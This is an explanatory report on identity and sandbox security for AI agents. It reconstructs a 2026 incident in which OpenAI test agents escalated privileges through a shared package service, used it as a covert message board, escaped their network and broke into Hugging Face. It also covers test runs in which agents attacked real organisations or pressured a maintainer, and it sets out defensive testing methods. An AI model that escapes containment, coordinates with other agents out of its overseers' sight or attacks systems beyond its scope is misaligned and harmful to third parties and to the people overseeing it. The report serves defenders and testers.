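In the simplest arrangement, which early agents used, an agent acts as its user. The agent can't open anything the user couldn't, but the logs may not show whether the user or the agent deleted a file. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator may have to cancel the user's login to stop it.

A separate identity gives an agent its own permissions and log entries, and an administrator can revoke the agent's access without affecting anyone else. Companies already give programs such identities. The applications in the Microsoft cases logged in as service principals, which are accounts for software rather than people. These accounts don't have the second factor that protects an employee's login, since a program with a valid secret logs in by itself.

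One identity that serves many users or customers also concentrates their access. In the ConnectWise attack, Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address on almost 1,000 customers' systems, with successful sign-ins on more than 300. A shared agent could have the confused-deputy problem too. If it can read everyone's documents, Bob can ask it for one that only Alice may see, as he could with her vault in Managed Agents.

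Companies also tend to forget about software identities. GitGuardian wants every organisation to know which ones exist, who owns each and what it can access. GitGuardian (2026) found that about 60% of the policy violations it recorded involved long-lived secrets. An agent set up for a week's project and then abandoned may keep its access for years, so a separate identity needs a named owner and an end date.

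With token exchange, an agent can have its own identity while each token also names the user it is working for and permits only what both may do. Bob's request for Alice's document then fails because Bob has no right to it. The logs contain both names, and an administrator can block the agent while the user keeps working. An agent that runs at night without a user has only its own permissions, which should therefore be limited.

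Anthropic has moved some way towards this with Cowork's session tokens. In May 2026 it was still beginning to work out whether an agent should have its own identity across platforms or inherit its user's permissions, and thought the answer might be a mix of the two.

The US standards agency NIST has a project on identity and authorization for AI agents. Australia's cyber agency, the ACSC, led six agencies, including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in writing guidance on adopting agentic AI. Anthropic referred readers to both for the parts of agent security that containment doesn't cover, and called for identity standards that vendors could share. Without shared standards, a company that uses agents from several vendors may have to maintain separate rules for each, and a service may not be able to tell which agent sent a request or for whom.

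## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: how agents moved between systems

When several agents share one credential, the service that accepts it can't tell them apart, and the agents may be able to reach each other through that service. OpenAI's research environment had this weakness in 2026. Agents being tested there used a shared service to exchange messages and later to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. They found most of the credentials they needed as they went.

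Most of the evidence comes from the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account. It appeared on 16 July, when the company didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the accounts aren't fully independent. Staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research also studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices, but they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their review.

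### A package service that became a message board

OpenAI ran each test in its own container without a direct internet connection. Many tasks need software packages, so OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public sites and stores them. The containers could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

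On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this. The shared credential allowed them to write files as well as fetch packages, and every run could read what the others had written.

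The containers kept the runs' files and processes apart, but all the runs shared the storage behind Artifactory. A separate credential for each run, with permission only to read packages, would have stopped the runs from writing the notes and identified which run made each request.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory fetch outside pages. Artifactory was a confused deputy because it used its legitimate internet connection for agents that had none. Restricting it to a fixed list of package sites would have limited what it could fetch. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

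Agents in another workload could browse the web through a cache that OpenAI controlled. On the same day, they found already public tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository and run a small relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in.

### From the shared credential to administrator

In June, OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the benchmark without its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that its production harness and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Without those protections,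 only the sandbox and the network were left to contain the agents.

On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in an old Artifactory function for renewing tokens. The function accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a valid one with administrator rights. An agent needed only the shared credential to use the function. A proper signature check would have stopped the escalation, as would blocking the function, which package installation didn't require. Within 22 minutes of getting the token, agents created two administrator accounts. They later installed plugins that let them run commands on the server.

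The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI's report doesn't explain that advice. A hacking test is bound to produce suspicious traffic, which may have made the alert look less serious. The monitoring had worked, but nothing required a run to stop once its agents were probing systems outside their task. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. If responders can't conclusively dismiss an alert from its model monitoring within 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity.

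The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised accounts and plugins, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed function and restricted the requests agents could make. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance.

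### A separate flaw from 8 July

The repair closed the route that agents had used to become administrators, but Artifactory was still connected to the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to open a public bug tracker. OpenAI attributes the July escape to a previously unknown vulnerability, separate from the shared credential that had let agents find each other in May and become administrators in June.

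Removing the credential still had some effect. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens valid for a year from Artifactory without logging in, but they failed to turn this access into administrator rights. JFrog has since fixed the vulnerabilities. It warns in its release notes that an attacker could combine several of them into a critical attack if a server allows anonymous access, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Artifactory disables anonymous access by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it in production.

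The message board also came back, with agents now putting their messages in directory names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this required only the permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Removing the shared credential had left the shared storage in place, whereas a separate package cache for each run would have removed both.

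On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It got out through Artifactory instead, which was an approved destination. Files had left Claude Cowork in a similar way, through Anthropic's API, which was also an approved destination.

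### Footholds in other people's accounts

Once on the internet, the agents found a leaked credential for an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept stolen data and tools there. They also exploited a web application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. This gave them administrator rights inside the customer's container, and they used the container to launch their attack. Modal has said that its own platform and isolation were not compromised.

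On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the tokens gave write access and posted them on the message board, where agents in later runs could find them. The Hacker News reports that, by OpenAI's count, agents accessed four accounts on four outside services, two of which they only read.

The control available to OpenAI was the network boundary. OpenAI couldn't have protected these credentials with a broker, because they belonged to others. Their owners could have revoked them, and a login would have made the application on Modal harder to attack.

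### From one container to several clusters

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that automatically process the datasets users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file that caused a worker to return its environment variables, which included production credentials. Agents posted some of these credentials on the message board 26 minutes later. That afternoon, an agent used another flaw in the processing system to run its own command on a worker. By the end of the incident, agents had run code on 41 workers.

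The workers ran in containers that Hugging Face managed with Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines, or cluster. Agents requested the underlying machine's credentials from the cloud's metadata service. OpenAI reports that they gained full control of "at least one" machine. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which follows Hugging Face's timeline, gives the number as 11. The two counts are compatible, and Hugging Face could see more of its own machines than OpenAI could. Intelliway's article also reports that agents read a single stored object containing 136 production keys.

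The agents got furthest with a credential for a connector, the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's Kubernetes identity to read the credential. It then listed about 54 places the connector could reach and gained what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent" access to a cluster. At that stage, it used this access to take an inventory. Early on 12 July, agents started new containers in two connected clusters, and at least one of the containers had access to the files of the machine it ran on. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code in one container to controlling parts of several clusters.

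Hugging Face had used the same connector credential across clusters and given it Kubernetes' highest level of privilege, according to the security company Anzenna. A separate, limited credential for each cluster would have kept a break-in at one from giving access to the others.

| Credential or trust used | Boundary that failed | Control that would have stopped that step |
|---|---|---|
| Public users' tokens | Hugging Face's check of who was uploading | Revoking tokens once they appear in public |
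| The worker's trust in an uploaded file | Between a user's file and the worker's own secrets and commands | Processing files in a sandbox that holds no production credentials |
| Temporary credentials from the metadata service | Between a container and the cloud account of its machine | Blocking containers from the metadata service |
| The worker's Kubernetes identity | Between a container and other services' secrets | An identity that can't read the connector's credential |
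| The connector credential | Between clusters | A limited credential for each cluster |
| A key for joining the company's VPN | Between outside machines and the internal network | A single-use key tied to a known machine |
| A key for signing access tokens | Between users' private files | A separate service that signs approved tokens and keeps the key |

The last column is partly inference, but Hugging Face has made several of the changes it lists. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, restricted access to cloud metadata, isolated its clusters and tightened the rules on which containers may start.

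One of these limits had already worked in a single case. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack, obtained a machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. The credentials let it read information about that machine and its own container, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. Least privilege therefore limited what the agent could do with a leaked credential. Other agents got further because they had a different credential with broader read access.

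Agents used the VPN key to connect the container on Modal to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network protections around the company's source code. Intelliway counts 181 such enrolments during the campaign, each with a random machine name, whereas a single-use key would have allowed only one.

With the signing key, agents could create their own access tokens. They forged one and used it to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file contained material for CyberGym, a related benchmark. A signing service modelled on OpenSSH's monitor would have kept the key out of the agents' reach.

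*Every credential was a read*, an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline by the security vendor Delinea, summarizes the escalation in twelve steps. In ten, agents read something, and in the other two they made tokens from what they had read. Delinea's interest in identity security may have shaped this account, but OpenAI's event table supports it. The intrusion also depended on software flaws, especially at the start. After that, the agents often needed only to read a stored key and use it as intended.

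Agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified one private repository and opened a draft change that triggered an automatic build but never reached production. The last recorded action came on 13 July at 14:14 UTC, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and has said that the only customer content the agents accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets. OpenAI also describes agents reading ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset, which may have been one of the five.

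### The signing key in the cache

Meanwhile, on 13 July, agents had broken into OpenAI's Artifactory again. They used another unknown flaw to run code inside it and copy the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They then forged a token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI learned of this only when it investigated new activity six days later.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents decrypted the key and used it to make a new administrator token. They didn't need a surviving account or a hidden program on the server, because the service still accepted tokens signed with the key.

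Revoking tokens or deleting accounts can't end this kind of access while the signing key is valid, because anyone who holds the key can make another token. OpenAI would have had to replace the key so that Artifactory rejected anything signed with the old one. Closing the cache to anonymous readers would have stopped these agents from finding the old key, but anyone who had already copied it could still have used it.

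This access also let agents reach OpenAI's cloud Kubernetes service. Agents used cloud credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 secrets from the company's secrets manager, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A narrower role for that machine would have limited how many secrets they could read. In another run that day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to its host machine. A patched kernel would have prevented this move.

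The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read the secrets and took over the machine. OpenAI says that none of its customers' data was affected and that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

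### What outsiders have reconstructed

During the attack, the security company HiddenLayer catalogued two public Hugging Face repositories where agents stored their working material. It retrieved 510 of 544 objects, including tools, command output and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which presents these findings, notes that they cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108. Those hours include the escalation inside Hugging Face. Because HiddenLayer collected the files as the attack happened, they offer a partial check on the accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face later assembled from logs.

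Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts agreed the activity was consistent with those agents. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought it looked like an attempt to find a way in, but saw no evidence of a breach.

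OpenAI's August report mentions one stolen token that day, which an agent used to look for a biology file. Probing the site itself would go further. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and privately notified Hugging Face of the newly found activity. The attribution rests on outside analysis, so it is less well supported than the companies' account of what happened in July. If it is right, OpenAI missed a warning more serious than a note asking for a file.

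### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the research environment to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound connections. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. The permanent design keeps this approach but allows some controlled access.

High-risk or untrusted code must now run in a virtual machine, where a flaw like the one agents exploited on 19 July would give them control of the sandbox's kernel instead of the real machine's. But virtual machines alone would not have been enough. On 9 July, agents already controlled the virtual machine around their sandbox, and the outbound network controls stopped the direct connection.

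OpenAI therefore restricts the network at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. An agent that defeats the sandbox's rules still has to get past the cluster's. OpenAI also bars workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. Agents had changed these boundaries on 19 July by creating load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines, and had potentially exposed part of the research environment.

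The two layers also need separate credentials. If one administrator key can change both, an agent that finds it doesn't have to defeat each layer separately. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials makes this a practical concern, and OpenAI now tells organisations to expect attacks on their security controls.

The change that most directly addresses the July escape is that OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every shared service that sandboxed code can still reach. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, including through another system, as happened with Artifactory. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only if their task needs one. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case.

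That service is still a shared route towards the internet, so it needs the closest scrutiny. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache to send write requests to Hugging Face with other people's tokens. A service that only returned stored pages would not have forwarded those requests, but one that fetches live pages has to block writes and unapproved credentials. It also has to keep one run's data from reaching another, or agents could use it as a new message board. METR and Redwood's review did not cover the redesign. OpenAI plans to test it regularly with its own models and set tripwires to detect agents that get through.

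## How lateral-movement tests of agent sandboxes are designed (2025 to 2026)

A company can look for routes like the ones OpenAI's agents used, before another agent finds them. An ordinary penetration test often starts outside the company's network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for AI attackers, separates breaking in through an exposed web application from post-exploitation, in which the attacker moves from that foothold to other machines.

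A test of an agent sandbox can skip the break-in, because the operator already lets the agent run code. The testers assume the agent is hostile or hijacked by a prompt injection. They give it the access any agent in that sandbox would have and find out what it can reach.

This assumption is pessimistic, but it keeps the results useful for longer, because a test of one prompt injection reveals little about next month's injections or the next model. Any route from the sandbox to the company's passwords exists regardless of what makes the agent take it, and OpenAI's agents took one without an attacker's help.

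In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a lateral-movement test of its own research platform. The attacking agent started with a command line on a developer's virtual machine, as an ordinary researcher would. Its goals were to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI ran the test in a staging environment, a separate copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data.

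### A map of what leads where

Before testing, defenders can map how access to one system leads to access to another. In this small example, each arrow means that access to the system on its left gives access to the one on its right.

sandbox → package service → cluster → secret store

The sandbox has a login for the package service. The package service's machine holds a credential for the cluster, and the cluster's identity can read the secret store. Nobody gave the agent permission to read the company's secrets, but it can reach them in three moves. Removing the cluster credential from that machine would stop the agent at the package service.

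Suppose a tester finds that code in the sandbox can also get a cluster credential from the metadata service. That adds an arrow directly from the sandbox to the cluster.

| Arrows removed from the new map | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | Package service, cluster, secret store |
| Sandbox → package service | Cluster, secret store |
| Package service → cluster | Package service, cluster, secret store |
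| Sandbox → cluster | Package service, cluster, secret store |
| Both arrows into the cluster | Package service |
| Cluster → secret store | Package service, cluster |

Removing the credential from the package service's machine was enough on the first map but has no effect by itself on the second. The best single arrow to remove is the one into the secret store, because both routes depend on it. The agent would still control the cluster, so the defenders should remove the other two arrows as well.

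A realistic map needs a separate entry for each level of access to a system. An ordinary user of the package service may only be able to fetch packages, while its administrator can run commands on its machine. Privilege escalation is then an arrow between two entries for the same system. OpenAI couldn't have drawn that arrow for Artifactory in June 2026, because the escalation relied on a flaw that nobody had reported. A map drawn from documentation contains only the arrows the defenders know about, and testing is meant to find the rest. Each secret a tester finds may add more arrows.

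### Six checks from inside the sandbox

Defenders can turn the map into a test plan. They run each check from inside the sandbox, using test accounts and fake secrets instead of real ones.

| Check | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Readable secrets | Search files, environment variables and running processes for credentials | They find only placeholder tokens |
| Metadata service | Request a credential from the internal address | The request gets no answer |
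| Neighbouring services | List the internal services that respond and the operations each one accepts | Both lists match what the task needs |
| Escape to the host | Put a marker file on the machine outside the sandbox and try to read it | The file stays out of reach |
| Traces of earlier runs | Leave a marker during one run and look for it during the next | The marker is gone |
| Tokens that work elsewhere | Try the session's token from a second sandbox, at a second service and after the session ends | Every attempt fails |

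The check of neighbouring services has to cover what an agent can do through each service as well as which addresses it can reach, because the files taken from Claude Cowork and the agents that escaped at OpenAI both left through approved services.

The search for traces should include anything one run can write and another can read. The agents left messages in directory names after OpenAI removed their shared credential, and a search of file contents would have missed these messages.

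A sandbox with a broken network connection would pass most of these checks. Testers therefore also need a positive control, an action that should succeed, to show that the test setup works. The failures they hope to see, such as a service refusing a token, are the negative controls.

### A vendor tests its own vault

Corvic AI sells a vault that acts as a credential broker. On 27 September 2026, its researchers tested the vault from inside the company's own sandbox. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 16 probes, covering seven kinds of control, gave the secure result the researchers had specified in advance.

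The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connector (a vault record that names a service and holds its credential). In one experiment, code in the sandbox queried GitHub for the logged-in user without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an identity. This positive control showed that the vault had attached a working credential.

As negative controls, the same code sent requests to OpenAI's API and to two echo services, which send back whatever they receive. The echoes contained no credential, and OpenAI rejected the request it received because the request had none. The vault had therefore not attached the GitHub key to any of these requests.

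Kenney and colleagues also looked for credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and in 12 files where programs commonly store them, and found none. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata addresses got no answer within six seconds. The researchers note that a timeout shows only that the address was unreachable during that run.

The connector in the other experiment, for an economic database called FRED, didn't work because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so they did not count this as a security failure. But nothing in the FRED experiment showed that the vault was attaching a usable key, so the clean echoes there are weaker evidence than those in the GitHub experiment.

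The researchers did not test redirects, hostnames whose address changes after the proxy checks it, OAuth renewal, MCP sessions, browser tools or a destination that an attacker has taken over. Some of these are close to faults in other products. OpenAI warns that a hostname's address can change after the check in Codex's proxy, and Docker's broker sent keys to the wrong server after a kit changed its destination. Corvic also chose the probes and ran them in its own account. Kenney and colleagues call the study a small functional check and think the most useful next step would be running an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

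### Canary credentials, scope and stop rules

A canary credential is a fake secret that defenders plant so that any use or appearance of it raises an alarm. On the map above, they could put a different canary in a sandbox file, on the package service's machine and in the secret store. The one that turns up would then show how far the agent got. A canary should not give access to anything.

In GitGuardian's test with a copy of ARTEX, the model found eight of nine planted credentials but declined to use them. A canary that reports only login attempts would have missed this, so testers should record when a program opens the file containing the canary, and search the agent's messages and outgoing traffic for the canary's text. A capable agent may also suspect a decoy and leave it alone, so an untriggered canary doesn't prove that the agent never reached it.

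Scope is the set of systems that the agent may attack. Testers should describe it in the prompt and also block network access to every other system, because an agent can misread or ignore the prompt. If the agent needs software for the task, testers can put copies inside the test network instead of giving the agent internet access.

A stop rule names the events that end a run, such as a connection outside the scope, the use of a real credential or a change to the machines that host the test. Testers should write the rule before the run, because a hacking test produces alarming traffic even when it goes to plan. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rule when they let the ExploitGym run continue in June.

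OpenAI is building tools that find and halt every run of a particular workload, agent or test. It is also working on a system that automatically ends a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. This would remove most stop rules' dependence on somebody being awake. OpenAI also plans to add deception-based tripwires, a category that includes canary credentials, and automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work.

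### Depth, time and detection

Defenders need to know much more than whether an agent escaped. They can measure depth by counting the arrows the agent crossed, and record when it crossed each one and what that cost. They can also record when the first alert came and how deep the agent was by then. An agent that reaches the secret store in two hours without an alert is probably a bigger problem than one that reaches the cluster in ten minutes but triggers an alert on the way.

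In AISI's exercise, the deepest attack chained five steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in usage charges. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI has fixed the misconfiguration, which also applied to its production platform.

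### Container escape in 18 tasks

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built a public benchmark that tests only the step from a container to its host. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and AISI, put a deliberate weakness in each of 18 tasks, either a misconfiguration or a known flaw in the container software or the kernel. The model gets a command line inside the container and succeeds if it reads a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine with no known flaws, so a model that escapes the container is still in a sandbox.

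Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Many attempts cost about $1. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, though a later part of the paper gives 56% for Opus. Both models did well on the easier tasks, which a security professional could solve in under half an hour. They escaped 40% of the time at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model escaped at the top two.

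Within two months, Marchand and colleagues updated the paper to report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task, including the hardest. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, and succeeding once in five attempts is easier than succeeding every time. Even so, they show that the earlier scores of zero were weak evidence that models couldn't escape.

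In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox crashed, typically because the model's own exploit broke it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. For an operator, though, a crash that stops the agent may be only a partial success, since it can also interrupt other people's work.

The models also found four unintended ways out, two of which used a default login that the designers had left on the virtual machine. Testers therefore need to include their own equipment when they map possible ways out.

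Because every task contains a planted weakness, the benchmark can't measure how often a model would escape from a well-configured and fully updated container. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on ordinary Docker isolation alone. They cite the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

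Testers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely reproduced the monitoring a real company would have. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

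AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with a protected database. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal the data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, including credential theft and lateral movement. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

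Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later updated the counts, including the first completions of a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

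| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. The true rates for the two versions of Mythos Preview might therefore differ less than their scores do, although the newer one's success on Cooling Tower is evidence of a real improvement. The average number of steps completed gives a clearer picture than completions alone. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but got through 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

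AISI cautions that its ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, because nobody monitors them or responds to attacks and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) makes the test harder by adding a second agent that defends the network during the attack. One of its networks had about 20 machines in seven segments, with weaknesses such as default passwords, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender. AISI also plans ranges with active monitoring and incident response. Without these, testers can measure how far an attack gets and how long it takes, but they learn little about whether it would be detected.

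### What zero successes prove

Suppose an agent tries to escape from a sandbox 10 times and fails each time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the agent succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs don't affect one another, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

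| Runs without a success | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 299 | About 1% |

An agent that escaped in 26% of runs would still not escape in any run of a 10-run test about once in every 20 tests. Even at the 3% limit, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one escape in the next 100 runs, and a company may run its agents hundreds of times a day.

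The calculation also applies only to the conditions of the test. In Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so they warn that a model that never succeeds at one budget may still succeed at a larger one. GPT-5.2 gave up before using up its budget in 92% of its failed attempts. Such failures are weak evidence about the sandbox, so testers should count them separately. Testers can also tell the model which weakness to look for, which roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks. Failure despite that help is better evidence that the barrier works.

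This calculation doesn't work if agents can leave notes for later runs, because the chance of escape can rise from run to run and the runs no longer share a single p. Suppose an agent in run 12 finds a key and leaves it in a shared cache, and an agent in run 40 adds a note about which service accepts it. Even if none of the first 100 agents escapes, the agent in run 101 can start with the key and the address. At worst, the 100 runs are effectively one long attempt by a group. The formula with n = 1 then gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance of escape, so the test provides almost no evidence that the sandbox is secure.

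To measure the success rate of single agents, testers have to give each run its own credential and storage and wipe both afterwards. If agents will share a service in real use, testers should also test them in groups and count each group as one trial. If none of ten groups of ten agents succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26% per group, not 3% per agent.

Wiping the storage may not be enough if a model has learned from earlier runs. OpenAI notes that the agents that restarted the message board in July had been trained while agents could use the first board. It says the habit probably generalised from training with a collaboration tool. Either way, an agent starting a new run with an empty cache might still look for messages.

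### Tests that reached real companies

An agent that escapes the test network can harm people who never agreed to take part, although the formula counts the escape as a result. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs.

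Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour it was online. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

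The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%. At that rate, a trial of 100 runs would almost certainly include no such incident, though the runs differed too much to forecast from this rate.

Google's Gemini entered three companies in the test Irregular ran in May. In the third, it guessed a password instead of using a leaked credential. Google confirmed the incident in September and said Gemini had stopped once it got in. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar results in the same test, according to the SC Media commentary, which includes no counts.

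AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-range challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

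One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts. Agents in later runs used what it had left, so AISI's 122 runs were not fully independent. An error in some of AISI's prompts may have contributed to the agents' behavior by leading them to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but agents also behaved this way when the prompt was correct.

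The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. It is now adding this, and its staff must justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

None of the agents in Anthropic's or AISI's incidents had to defeat a sandbox, because the route to the internet was open. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside server that the testers own, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This check would probably have exposed the mistake at Irregular. Anthropic also thinks clear instructions about scope might have kept Claude off the internet. But an agent that believes everything it can reach is part of the exercise may misjudge which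 systems the instructions cover, so testers still need to block out-of-scope systems at the network level.

The machines that host a test also need protection, because the test no longer measures the sandbox if the attacker can reach the defender's credentials or the scoring system. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, describes an attacking agent that went after the platform hosting the lab when it couldn't get into its target. In another test, the attacker read the defending agent's instructions and took the defender's administrator credentials from files that both could open. The company uses these stories to promote its own approach, but they are consistent with what happened at AISI and OpenAI.

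### Human testers, scripts and models

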